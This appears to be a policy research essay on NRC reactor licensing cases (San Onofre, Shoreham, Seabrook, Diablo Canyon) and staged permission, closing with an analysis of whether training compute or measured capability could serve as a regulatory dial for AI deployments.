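The NRC staff answered that 50.59 had no bearing on the failure, because a licensee must verify a design before starting the 50.59 evaluation. In December 2013 the agency issued a White finding against Edison for failing to verify the Unit 3 design. The NRC (2015) later announced 17 improvements to its own work but concluded that 50.59 was still appropriate for replacing large components. None of this shows whether NRC reviewers would have noticed the problem.

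Utility Dive reports that a former NRC deputy administrator told the Inspector General that an amendment review might have exposed the flaw. The strongest evidence is that the inspection team later built its own ATHOS model and calculated a speed roughly double FIT-III's. If reviewers had built such a model before installation, they would probably have asked Mitsubishi to explain the difference.

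But reviewers don't necessarily repeat a supplier's calculations. If they had relied on Mitsubishi's documents, they would have found a validation report with the conclusion that FIT-III was suitable, and a 2002 comparison in which both FIT-III and ATHOS agreed well with a French experiment. To find the error, they would also have had to suspect the connection between two programs, since the inspectors found no problem with the one that calculated vibration. The NRC didn't find the error when it reviewed the 2008 applications, though that review covered narrower questions.

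A review would also have depended on what Edison disclosed. KPBS, a San Diego public broadcaster, reports that Edison left crucial design information out of a 2006 meeting with the NRC, although internal documents showed it knew of potential problems. A separate NRC investigation did not substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee deliberately withheld information from inspectors.

An ordinary paper review would more likely than not have missed the error, while a review with an independent flow calculation would probably have found it. Edison could have commissioned that calculation on its own, without any amendment. After the leak it hired Westinghouse and AREVA, and both found much higher speeds than FIT-III had calculated.

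### The 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing 50.59 as part of its main rewrite of reactor licensing under Executive Order 14300. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the proposal would let licensees use numerical risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. It would also let them make some changes to methods of analysis without review if they ran an acceptable program for verifying and validating their models and estimating the models' uncertainty.

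Public comments closed on August 31. As of early December, the change is still a proposal, with the final rule due in February 2027. In June, the NRC endorsed an industry method as a risk-based alternative to the existing criteria (PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*).

The NRC argues that risk results would help it identify which changes deserve its attention, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Licensees would also have to consider safety margins and defense in depth, the use of several independent protections. The agency also says that a licensee may now need a license amendment simply because a better computer program differs from the one in its safety report. San Onofre gives this argument some support. Under the eighth criterion, inspectors there questioned two stress programs that turned out to be acceptable, but they raised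 no such objection to FIT-III. Mitsubishi had used only one of five possible validation methods for FIT-III, so strict validation requirements might have done more good than the criterion did.

But a risk figure for the whole plant can hide a large change in the risk of one kind of accident. The NRC's model of San Onofre put core damage from a tube rupture at about 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Doubling the frequency of ruptures would add only one expected case of core damage in 2.3 million years, which could look minimal. A limit on large early releases of radioactivity would be harder to satisfy, because a burst tube lets radioactivity bypass the containment building. Both calculations need a realistic rupture frequency. If engineers had based it on experience with other steam generators, the result would have looked acceptable until San Onofre's tubes began to wear.

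The proposal on methods has a similar weakness. The NRC would approve a licensee's process for checking its models and no longer review every new method, much as it approved a software development process for unfinished reactor designs in the 1990s. A process that tested FIT-III and the vibration software separately could have passed both and still missed the gap error. It would also have had to check that each program's output was what the next one needed.

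The same package would let licensees choose a new set of quality assurance rules, under which the NRC would stop overseeing suppliers "when appropriate". The error at San Onofre began at a supplier, and an NRC inspection of Mitsubishi in 2013 documented how the two departments had misunderstood each other.

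## What happens when only the first step is authorized?

A low-power license lets a company test its reactor at up to about 5 percent power while a decision on full power is still pending. If full power is approved, the company has finished some of its tests early, but if it isn't, the company is left with a radioactive plant that it can't use. After disputes over evacuation planning in the 1980s, Shoreham, on Long Island, closed without ever going above 5 percent, while Seabrook, in New Hampshire, went on to full power and is still running.

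### Why 5 percent needs less emergency planning

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring approved emergency plans for the area around a plant as well as for the site itself. State and local governments normally write and carry out the off-site plans, so they can hold up a license by refusing to take part. In July 1982 the NRC added an exception, 10 CFR 50.47(d), that lets it issue a low-power license after assessing only the on-site plans. The exception is still in the regulation, according to eCFR.

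The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Loading* (1988), which revised the exception, relies on the smaller amounts of decay heat and fission products at low power. Ten hours after a loss-of-coolant accident, a typical pressurized-water reactor would need less than 10 gallons of water a minute, which its normal make-up system could easily supply. Operators would also have at least 10 more hours to act, even in the worst case.

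Some people who commented on the rule objected that a reactor at 5 percent power builds up substantial amounts of the most harmful isotopes in 8 to 40 days. The NRC answered that continuous running at 5 percent reduces the important fission products by a factor of about 20, and that a short test program reduces them further. The objection is partly right about iodine-131, with its eight-day half-life. After $t$ days at 5 percent power, the core contains a fraction

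$$0.05\left(1 - 2^{-t/8}\right)$$

of the iodine-131 it would hold after a long run at full power. Three weeks gives about 4 percent, so the shortness of the tests adds little to the factor of 20. It makes much more difference for the longer-lived cesium-137, because three weeks at 5 percent power produces only about as much of it as one day at full power.

Other commenters pointed out that the Chernobyl reactor had been at low power when it exploded. The NRC replied that American reactors lack the physical characteristics that let Chernobyl's power surge, and that Chernobyl had already built up fission products while running at full power. It conceded that, without an approved and tested off-site plan, it could not be as sure that people nearby would be protected if radioactive material escaped. But it argued that such an escape was extremely unlikely and that local agencies would probably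 have time to improvise.

The license does not allow a company to run at 5 percent power indefinitely. The NRC expected plants to spend at most a few weeks near that level. Plants run many of the tests below 1 percent, and those at 3 to 4 percent usually take a day or two.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (Lilco) had finished building Shoreham by 1984, and the NRC was satisfied that Lilco had resolved the technical safety questions. Suffolk County and the state of New York had concluded that nobody could devise an effective evacuation plan for such a densely populated area with so few ways out. They refused to write a plan or cooperate with the one Lilco had written.

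The NRC divided the tests into four phases: loading fuel, going critical while cold, heating up at about 1 percent power, and testing at 1 to 5 percent. It authorized the first two in November 1984 and the others in June 1985.

The county and Governor Mario Cuomo challenged both orders in court. In 1977 the NRC had concluded that the benefits of running Shoreham at full power outweighed the environmental harm. The challengers argued that a full-power license was now unlikely, so the NRC had to consider whether low-power testing was worthwhile on its own. The NRC replied that no plant was ever certain to get a full-power license, and that the challengers should not be allowed to obstruct the plant by pointing to a change they had caused.

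On July 3, 1985, a federal appeals court refused to block the low-power license, because the challengers had not shown that the NRC needed to redo its environmental review (Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1985)). The NRC issued the license the same day, and Lilco ran tests from July 7 to October 8 and again in August 1986.

According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the court dismissed the case in March 1987 without deciding who was right, because the tests had already made the core and coolant radioactive. Both sides agreed that further testing would add little environmental harm, from "minor" to "virtually zero". Taking the first step therefore ended the legal dispute over whether the NRC should have allowed it.

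The NRC issued Shoreham a full-power license on April 21, 1989. By then Lilco had agreed with New York State to close the plant and hand it over for dismantling. The Long Island Power Authority, the state body that took over the plant, puts Shoreham's final cost at nearly $5.5 billion, compared with an original estimate of $65 million.

The reactor had produced about as much heat as it would have in two days at full power. That was enough to require a radioactive decommissioning, which the authority completed in 1994 for around $180 million. The authority also paid a Pennsylvania utility about $45 million to take the fuel, which was still almost new. If Lilco had never started the reactor, it could have sold the fuel more easily and treated most of the plant as ordinary industrial buildings. Clearing an unused plant would also have cost something, so the added cost of dismantling was somewhat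 less than $180 million. Even the full $180 million was only about 3 percent of what Shoreham cost to build.

Supporters of the plant, including a local school district, later made an argument much like the county's. They told a federal court that Lilco was dismantling Shoreham bit by bit before anyone had reviewed the environmental effects, which would make it harder to choose full-power operation. According to an NRC court filing, the court rejected this argument in January 1990 because the supporters had not shown imminent irreparable injury. Later that year the NRC ruled that the environmental review did not have to consider resumed operation.

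### How Seabrook got its low-power license

Part of Seabrook's evacuation zone was in Massachusetts, whose government refused to take part in planning. So the owners wrote their own "Seabrook Plan for Massachusetts Communities", which the NRC reviewed. Meanwhile, the finished plant earned nothing, and its largest owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, filed for bankruptcy in January 1988.

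The dispute also delayed low-power testing. When the NRC created its exception in 1982, it said in the accompanying explanation that it would still review systems for promptly warning the public. An NRC appeal board's decision in the Seabrook case drew the commissioners' attention to this requirement. They dropped it in the 1988 rule because they judged the risk too low to justify it.

Nearly 1,700 people and organizations commented on the proposal, about two to one in favor, and most based their position on what they thought it would mean for Seabrook. The NRC acknowledged that Seabrook was the only plant it expected the change to affect in the near term, but argued that the change addressed a general safety question that deserved a general answer. The technical case for the change seems sound, but the NRC still relaxed a condition for the first step while one applicant was having trouble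 meeting it.

Seabrook received its low-power license on May 26, 1989, and went critical on June 13, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Public Hearing to Discuss the Results of NRC Region 1* (1989).

### The natural-circulation test

On June 22, the crew began the last test of the low-power program. They would shut off all four reactor coolant pumps to see whether temperature differences alone kept water moving through the core. The reactor ran at about 3 percent power to imitate the decay heat after a normal shutdown.

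The written procedure required the crew to trip the reactor if the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls coolant pressure, fell below 17 percent. The level was about 28 percent when the test began. The New Hampshire Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Investigation Concerning Seabrook Low Power Testing Transient Event* (1989) gives approximate times for what followed.

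| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:19 p.m. | Operators shut off the pumps |
| About 12:26 | A valve that sends steam to the condenser sticks open; the coolant cools and shrinks, so the pressurizer level falls |
| 12:29 | The level passes 17 percent; the shift supervisor mentions "your limit" to the test director but does not trip the reactor |
| 12:31 | Operators discover the open valve and close it; the level bottoms out at 14.5 percent |
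| 12:32 | An NRC inspector tells the startup manager that the crew has violated the limit |
| 12:34 | NRC inspectors tell the test director and the assistant operations manager |
| 12:36 | The supervisor orders a trip because pressure is approaching a different limit |

By 12:36 the level was back up to 21 percent. The test director had told the supervisor of the NRC's concern, but the NRC's observers could not tell whether their prompting led to the trip. The NRC, the state and the company agreed that the public had not been in danger.

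The operators thought the 17 percent limit only marked the point where the test would stop producing useful data. The attorney general's office also described it that way and saw no safety or operational concern in crossing it. But *Activities for the Week of 6/27/89*, an NRC memo (Hodges, 1989), attached a different explanation from New Hampshire Yankee, which ran the plant. At 17 percent, the pressurizer's heaters switch off automatically and a flow that normally preheats incoming water stops. Operators may then be unable to use the backup spray without exceeding a temperature limit on its nozzle, and without the heaters and spray they cannot control the pressure. The limit required them to trip the reactor before that happened. The later rise in pressure, which led the supervisor to trip the reactor, is consistent with this explanation.

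### Why nobody enforced the limit

The plant had two chains of command in the control room. The operating crew controlled the reactor. The startup crew ran the test and could end it or recommend a reactor trip. Almost every manager in the line above them was there too.

Each group failed to act for a different reason. The shift supervisor knew about the limit but treated it as guidance. The test director knew that it required a trip, but stepped back once he saw that the supervisor knew about it (Feigenbaum (1989), in *Erratum to Reply to a Notice of Violation*). The startup manager was trying to work out whether the supervisor had an overriding reason not to trip the reactor. The senior managers didn't know that the limit existed. The test director had briefed the operators one at a time that morning, but nobody had briefed them together.

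The control room held 57 people, more than ever before, partly because the company was using the test as a training exercise. The attorney general's office found no sign of confusion or open pressure. But some employees described feeling "on show", and the office thought an "unspoken momentum" to complete the test might have discouraged the crew from stopping. Other employees disagreed, and neither the NRC nor the company identified the crowd as a cause.

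The company's engineers wrote that the stuck valve was known to be non-operational before the test, because a work request from 1987 was still waiting for a final check at operating temperature and pressure. The crew used it anyway. It was one of three valves used to cool the plant down. The second was already out of service because of air leaks and turned out to be binding too, and the third showed early signs of the same fault.

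### What the NRC required before a restart

That afternoon, the station manager promised the NRC's resident inspector that the plant would not restart without the agency's agreement. The vice president in charge of nuclear production then discussed restart preparations with NRC officials by telephone. He and his colleagues thought the promise made this acceptable, but the officials thought the company was hurrying to resume testing before it understood why its staff had ignored a written limit.

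On June 23, the NRC confirmed the company's promise in a letter and prepared to send an inspection team. The vice president lost his job in July. Edward Brown, New Hampshire Yankee's president, told a public meeting in September that managers should have demanded answers about the failure before mentioning a restart. In October the NRC proposed a $50,000 fine, according to its *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action* (1989).

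The inspection team concluded that the operators had performed well apart from failing to trip the reactor. The company's corrective plan grew to 55 items, including joint briefings before each shift, simulator training for 13 of the tests and clearer instructions on when to end a test. The NRC reviewed every item but still saw some minor departures from procedure in simulator drills that December. On January 9, 1990, it agreed that the plant could restart.

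The NRC issued the full-power license in March 1990. The reactor had two unplanned trips during one period of the climb to full power, but NRC inspectors found that the test results either met the test criteria or had been properly evaluated. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld the NRC's authorization in January 1991 (Cordes (1991), in *Litigation Report 1991-02*).

### Was the first step worth taking?

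Supporters of low-power licenses say that testing early produces useful information at little risk and saves time. Seabrook fits the first claim well. At 3 percent power, the company learned that its operators and managers disagreed about whether a written test limit was binding. It also found the faulty valves, though it could have found those by repeating a 1985 test that didn't require starting the reactor. In that test, the crew moved all twelve steam dump valves at operating temperature and pressure, using no nuclear heat.

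The tests at Shoreham were also safe, but almost all of their value depended on running the plant afterwards. Results showing that the core matched its design did not help an owner who was about to dismantle the plant.

Early testing probably saved Seabrook time. Correcting the problems took more than six months, but the company finished about two months before it received its full-power license in March 1990. If it had waited for the license to start testing and made the same mistake, correcting it would have delayed full power. The delay might have been shorter than six months, because the company would have had more reason to hurry if it already had the license.

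The case for a low-power license therefore depends heavily on how likely the plant is to run. Let $p$ be that probability, $S$ the saving from early testing if it runs, and $C$ the added cost of dismantling it if it doesn't. On these costs alone, testing early is worthwhile if

$$pS > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+S}.$$

Suppose $C$ is $180 million and each month of delay costs $50 million. If early testing saves four months, $S$ is $200 million and the plant needs at least a 47 percent chance of running. If it saves one month, the plant needs at least a 78 percent chance. Suffolk County essentially argued that Shoreham's chance had fallen. The NRC replied that a full-power license is never certain, which is true but applies equally to a plant with a 90 percent chance and one with a 20 percent chance. In the 1988 rulemaking, a commenter complained that Lilco had irradiated Shoreham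 unnecessarily, and the NRC said it would handle such questions case by case.

Opponents were right that testing contaminates a plant. Their claim that it creates momentum toward full power is harder to judge. Shoreham closed even after it was tested, so any momentum there could be overcome. Seabrook opened, but its owners had already spent billions of dollars, which gave them a much stronger reason to continue than a few weeks of tests did. The best evidence of momentum comes from Seabrook's control room, where it may have affected one decision for a few minutes.

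Shoreham is also weaker evidence than it seems that a low-power license leaves the decision about full power open. The NRC granted both plants full-power licenses, and Shoreham closed because its owner made an agreement with the state that was outside the NRC's control.

At Seabrook, the results of the June test led the NRC's inspectors to demand changes at the plant. Opponents asked the licensing board to reopen the case and consider those results in its hearing on whether the plant should run, but the board refused. The opponents' appeal was still pending when the NRC agreed to the restart.

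## Can permission be withdrawn, and who then checks the work?

After the failed test at Seabrook, the NRC kept the reactor shut by holding the company to a promise, and left the low-power license in force. At Diablo Canyon in California, it suspended the license. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) received permission on September 22, 1981, to load fuel and test Unit 1 at up to 5 percent power, but lost it on November 19, before loading any fuel. The company needed more than two years to get it back. It first had to have outside firms check the design, and people argued from the start about how independent those firms were.

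### A diagram of the wrong unit

Diablo Canyon has two pressurized-water reactors with mirror-image layouts. After construction began, oil exploration revealed an earthquake fault, the Hosgri, within three miles of the site. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, let construction continue but ordered an extensive reexamination of the plant's earthquake design. An NRC appeal board approved the result in June 1981, according to *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1984), a federal appeals court opinion on the plant's licenses.

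Engineers design pipe supports for how strongly an earthquake would shake the part of the building where the pipe is. PG&E's consultants, URS/Blume, calculated the shaking at different places in the annulus, a ring-shaped space inside the containment building. But PG&E used a drawing of Unit 2 to match these figures to locations in Unit 1, so in effect it designed some Unit 1 supports for the shaking on the opposite side of the building.

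PG&E found the error while answering a special NRC request for information. The Press' *More flaws in new N-plant* (1981) credits a junior analyst, who noticed the reversed diagrams on September 22, the day the NRC issued the license. The plant superintendent told the NRC's resident inspector on September 27, and PG&E agreed not to load fuel until it resolved the problem.

The NRC staff had published its first safety evaluation of the plant in 1974. In January 1982, NRC chairman Nunzio Palladino explained to a congressman how the mistake got through. The staff had reviewed PG&E's design criteria, models and methods and found them reasonable. The errors came in when engineers put data into the calculations, a step the staff did not explicitly review. The supports could therefore have been wrong even if the earthquake experts were right about the fault and the methods.

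The company's own quality assurance should have covered that step. But PG&E did not apply the NRC's quality assurance rules to its safety-related service contractors until late 1977 or early 1978, and it handled much of its work with Blume informally. On October 22, 1981, NRC inspectors also found that PG&E could not verify the equipment weights it had given Blume. When PG&E recalculated the weights from drawings of the finished plant, it got different numbers. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #100*, reports that five air-conditioning units near the top of the containment building weighed 150,000 pounds each, while the designers had assumed 45,000.

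### Why the Commission could stop the plant

The NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981) took effect immediately, and PG&E had 20 days to answer or demand a hearing. The commissioners concluded that, contrary to PG&E's application, some safety equipment might not withstand an earthquake, and said they would not have issued the license in September if they had known this.

Commissioner Thomas Roberts agreed that PG&E should have the design checked but dissented from the suspension. The reactor contained no fuel, PG&E had promised in writing not to load any without the staff's agreement, and two NRC inspectors were at the site. He thought the Commission could have relied on the promise, added a condition to the license, or held a hearing first.

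Roberts was right that the public faced very little immediate risk, but the same facts made suspension unusually easy. The reactor had no fuel, and so no decay heat to remove, which made it safe to leave idle. Workers could rebuild supports inside the containment building without exposure to radiation, and nobody yet depended on the plant's electricity. If the analyst had noticed the diagrams after a year at full power, PG&E would have had to repair a radioactive plant and replace the lost power, and the Commission would have had a harder decision.

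The Commission could also point to a specific mistake. On September 21 it had rejected claims that the plant's quality assurance was deficient, but two months later it suspended the license largely for that reason. Opponents had made the general complaint for years, and the Commission accepted it only after someone found a wrong diagram.

It also helped that the license rested on specific statements about the design. The Commission had relied on them in allowing PG&E to load fuel and run at low power, so it could show which ones were now in doubt. Suspending the license gave the NRC more control than a promise would have, because PG&E could not load fuel until the Commission was satisfied with the results of the review, and the NRC had to approve both the reviewers and their plan.

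### Choosing what to check

The Commission required an independent design verification program. Phase I covered work that earthquake-related contractors had done before June 1978, and PG&E had to complete it before loading fuel. The NRC's *Diablo Canyon Unit 1* (1981), a staff letter of the same date, set out what became Phase II. Phase II covered other contractors and PG&E's own design work, and PG&E had to finish it before going above 5 percent power.

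The reviewers were to check whether each organization's quality assurance procedures met the regulations and whether people had followed those procedures. They also had to identify every point in the design chain where one group passed information to another. Then they would repeat or check a sample of calculations, concentrating on areas where the first steps had revealed weaknesses. PG&E had to propose rules in advance for enlarging the sample if problems appeared.

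Those rules matter because a small sample can easily miss errors. If a fraction $p$ of the calculations are wrong and reviewers check $n$ of them at random, the chance that they find no errors is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If 5 percent of a plant's calculations contain errors, a random sample of 20 has about a 36 percent chance of containing none. Choosing the sample from weak areas makes it more likely to include an error, but its error rate is then a poor estimate of the rate in the whole plant.

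The sample grew after the first Phase I results. The reviewers recommended checking more, and PG&E went further, deciding to recheck the earthquake design of all safety-related structures, systems and components with help from the engineering company Bechtel. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Diablo Canyon* (1983) attributes most of the engineering work and plant modifications since mid-1982 to this expanded effort, which was much larger than the NRC had envisioned.

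Phase II began with three systems: the backup supply of water to the steam generators, the control room's ventilation, and part of the electrical distribution system. The reviewers found five problems that might also affect other systems, so they extended their checks to areas such as the separation of electrical circuits and the effects of jets from broken pipes. The NRC added an audit of construction quality, in case construction had weaknesses similar to those in the design.

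By June 30, 1983, the reviewers had opened 321 files. Each file recorded a question, which could turn out to be a misunderstanding. They sorted confirmed design errors by consequence:

| Class | What the reviewers had found | What PG&E had to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The design exceeded a criterion or operating limit | Modify the plant or change an operating procedure |
| B | Same | Show by more realistic calculation or retesting that the equipment was acceptable |
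| C | Incorrect engineering or installation, but within the limits | No physical modification |

Class B deserves some suspicion, because engineers who know a calculation has failed have a reason to look for a more favorable one. But the original calculation may have been needlessly pessimistic. In this program an outside reviewer had to accept the new calculation, which is a better safeguard than leaving the decision to the plant's own staff.

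The NRC staff found errors in about 20 percent of the computer analyses it examined of supports for small pipes. Experience had led the staff to expect 10 percent or less. PG&E then reviewed about 130 of these analyses and reported that, with the errors corrected, every support in the completed calculations was acceptable. The design had enough margin to absorb the errors, but PG&E could not have known that without redoing the work.

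The reanalysis and modifications took more than 2 million hours of professional work, roughly a year's work for a thousand people. Lochbaum writes that the plant had cost $4.2 billion by the summer of 1981 and that PG&E spent another $1.6 billion before starting it. The $1.6 billion covers the whole delay, so the checks and repairs cost less than that. In 1988 the California Public Utilities Commission (1988) was still examining whether the plant's costs had been reasonable.

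### The first reviewer's drafts

PG&E had chosen a reviewer before the suspension. In late September 1981, it asked Robert Cloud, whose engineering firm had previously worked on Diablo Canyon, to look for other earthquake design errors. On October 9, Cloud presented the NRC with a plan for what he called an independent assessment.

At a meeting on November 3, PG&E's lawyer, a senior vice president and Cloud all gave the NRC the impression that PG&E had not yet seen Cloud's results. Cloud had already sent the company drafts, and PG&E's staff had returned comments. The NRC learned of this from two congressmen's offices. The NRC's *Special Investigation* (1982), based on sworn testimony from 25 people, found that PG&E received three drafts before the NRC received any. Six of the 26 people on PG&E's side of the November meeting had known about drafts. Two of the six recognized the statements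 as misleading, but neither told a supervisor or the NRC.

The lawyer and the vice president testified that they hadn't known about the drafts. Cloud said he had meant the final report. The NRC concluded that PG&E had made a material false statement, because the staff would have asked for the drafts and comments if they had known about them. In March 1982 PG&E disputed the conclusion and denied any intent to mislead.

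It is less clear that sending the drafts was wrong in itself. Both companies regarded it as standard practice, and neither PG&E nor the NRC had told Cloud to do otherwise. Some comments were useful corrections. One PG&E employee objected to a paragraph stating that the company had given equipment suppliers no design information, when the next page explained that PG&E had tested or analyzed the equipment itself and so had nothing to send. Other comments were editorial and would have made the report less critical of PG&E. Cloud's staff all testified that nobody had pressured them to accept the comments.

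The commissioners discussed this in a closed meeting, recorded in the NRC's *Briefing on an Investigation and a Proposed Enforcement Action* (1981). Victor Gilinsky thought a client could reasonably read a draft if everyone knew about it. He cared whether the exchange was "on the table or under the table." Peter Bradford pointed out that PG&E had said it did not have the report and had offered this as proof that the report was independent. An NRC official contrasted this with the South Texas plant, whose owner had told its consultant to send only the final report. Gilinsky doubted that the owner would do that again.

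### What counts as independent

In an NRC staff memo, *Diablo Canyon Unit 1, Seismic Verification*, Skjei (1981) judged Cloud's firm and another candidate, Teledyne Engineering Services, against proposed criteria. Both failed the criterion on previous earthquake design work for PG&E. Cloud's firm had begun a major project at Diablo Canyon in 1979, and Teledyne had done a $1.2 million project on pipe supports. Cloud himself had also worked at Teledyne around 1970, alongside William Cooper, who later led Teledyne's review.

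In February 1982, Palladino sent Congress the NRC's final criteria for reviewers, which put competence first. Reviewers could not have been directly involved in the work they would check. The NRC would also consider whether PG&E had previously hired their firm for similar work, and whether individual reviewers had worked for PG&E, owned significant amounts of its stock, or had relatives working there.

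Under other rules, a reviewer could either issue only a final report, with no earlier comments from PG&E, or keep a record of every comment, every resulting change and the reason for it. At the November meeting, PG&E's side had promised that the company and the NRC would receive the report at the same time. The written criteria instead required the NRC to distribute it to all parties, which would stop PG&E from controlling who saw it.

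Congressmen John Dingell and Richard Ottinger called this unsatisfactory. They told the NRC that it had confused independence with competence and with freedom from conflicts of interest. A reviewer who owned no PG&E stock could still let PG&E shape the work, and they cited evidence that Cloud and the company had tailored the scope of the review together. They believed the reviewer's client should be the public. They also recalled Palladino's statement in November that freedom from editorial comment was essential.

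They identified the main weakness in a list of financial ties. But a rule against any previous work for PG&E would have excluded both Cloud and Teledyne, and the NRC needed people who could recognize a bad earthquake calculation. Senator Alan Simpson had also warned that the criteria might become a model for the whole industry, which would need enough qualified reviewers. The record of comments was a sensible answer because outsiders could use it to look for influence directly instead of guessing from a firm's past contracts.

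In March 1982 PG&E proposed Teledyne as the new lead reviewer, to manage Phase I, and the NRC approved the choice. Cloud's firm, whose independence had been in doubt, stayed on to check the earthquake design but now reported to Teledyne. R. F. Reedy, Inc. reviewed quality assurance, and Stone & Webster took the other design work and the construction audit.

The stronger change was that reviewers had to document their contacts with PG&E and open meetings on substantive matters to the NRC, the state and the plant's opponents. NRC inspectors examined conflict-of-interest statements and interviewed reviewers confidentially, covering more than three quarters of the people at the three main Phase I firms. They found some former Bechtel employees but concluded that nobody had a continuing financial interest. In June 1983 the opponents' lawyer complained about a meeting the NRC staff had not attended.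 The staff thought PG&E's side might have presented its views improperly there, but decided this had not influenced the reviewers.

The reviewers' findings had led to a vast expansion of the work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were protecting PG&E. But once PG&E started rechecking everything, the reviewers' job was largely to verify its new analysis. Brookhaven National Laboratory gave the NRC a further check by doing its own calculations of how the annulus would shake and analyzing some of the piping.

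### Getting the license back

In late 1982 the Commission approved a plan to restore permission in steps.

| Date | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| October 1983 | PG&E completes the reanalysis and modifications |
| November 8, 1983 | The Commission allows fuel loading and tests before criticality |
| January 25, 1984 | It allows tests of the heated systems |
| March 20, 1984 | The NRC's appeal board accepts the design verification |
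| April 13, 1984 | The Commission restores the rest of the low-power license |
| August 10, 1984 | It approves full power, but a court blocks the license |
| October 31, 1984 | The court lets the license go ahead |

The appeal board had reopened the case in April 1983 at the request of the governor and the Joint Intervenors, local opponents who included San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace. According to PG&E's *Answer of Pacific Gas and Electric Company to Petitions for Review*, the board heard 39 disputed issues over fifteen days, beginning on October 31. PG&E could load fuel while the board considered the case, but it could not start the chain reaction until the board had decided. If the board had ruled against PG&E, the company could have unloaded fuel that was still unused. At Shoreham, by contrast, the core became radioactive before the court finished with the case.

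Mothers for Peace challenged the low-power and full-power licenses in the D.C. Circuit. In December 1984 the court found that the NRC had wrongly licensed operators based on simulator training that its rules did not yet recognize, and had wrongly refused a hearing on construction quality when it twice extended the plant's license. The court still upheld the licenses, because the NRC had since changed the simulator rule and the judges thought the construction problems described in the opponents' evidence would not have affected safety.

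The group also argued that emergency plans should allow for an earthquake during a radioactive release. The court accepted the NRC's view that this was too unlikely to consider for one plant. In May 1985 the full court agreed to rehear only that question (D.C. Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985)), and in April 1986 it upheld the NRC again (D.C. Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986)).

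## Which quantity of an AI deployment could play the part of reactor power?

The closest match to a reactor's thermal power is a pair of quantities: what an AI system may do without a person's approval, and how many copies of it are running. No single quantity does everything that thermal power does. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into building a model, but it is a poor match because nobody can reduce it once the model exists.

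The model is the trained program at the center of an AI system. The developer of a language model first trains it to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The developer then usually applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems or giving good answers. An agent is a model that can also act, for example by running programs, changing files or sending email.

### Four tests taken from the reactor

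Power is convenient to raise in steps because it has four properties, and each suggests a test for an AI quantity.

1. Neutron detectors follow the power continuously, and engineers calibrate them against the heat the plant produces. The measurement test is whether staff can read the quantity while the system runs, and whether an outsider would get the same reading.
2. Operators can bring a reactor to 50 percent power and keep it there. The control test is whether the people running an AI system can choose a level and hold it.
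3. A trip stops the chain reaction within seconds. The reversal test is whether staff can lower the quantity faster than trouble develops.
4. Decay heat rises roughly in proportion to power. The harm test is whether more can go wrong as the quantity rises, and whether equal steps add about equal danger.

Even reactor power doesn't meet these requirements perfectly. A reactor still produces decay heat after it trips, and the vibration that broke steam dryers at Quad Cities did not grow in proportion to power.

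### Training compute

For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate training compute as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

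That is just under the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$, above which the provider of a general-purpose model has extra duties. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at $10^{26}$.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, the company's chief science officer disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish said that a threshold of $10^{26}$ alone can miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended $10^{25}$ since June.

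The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Even so, a developer can apparently build a model near the frontier without reaching California's threshold.

Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years and $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ in three, which is below the EU's threshold too.

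Compute is also harder to count than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include failed training runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. A company could choose what to include so that its total stays just under a threshold. They also point out that newer models do better when they use more compute on each question, which a total of training compute leaves out.

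A developer can choose a model's training compute in advance, but can lower it for a running service only by replacing the model. In that respect, training compute is more like a reactor's size than its power. It partly indicates what the system could do but doesn't measure what the system is doing today.

### Measured capability

A limit on capability itself would avoid some of these problems. Developers already rely on capability tests in their frontier safety frameworks, the published rules that set which safeguards each test result requires. The research group Epoch AI combines many standard tests into one general measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first models trained to reason step by step appeared in September 2024. The group's 90 percent confidence interval for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025,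 is about 3 points wide, or nearly three months of progress at that rate.

The index should rise by the same amount for equally impressive gains, but Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about may not rise in step with it. At the index's launch, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. A high score also doesn't guarantee competence at a particular job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two top-scoring models did not meet Epoch's standard for its own employees on real tasks.

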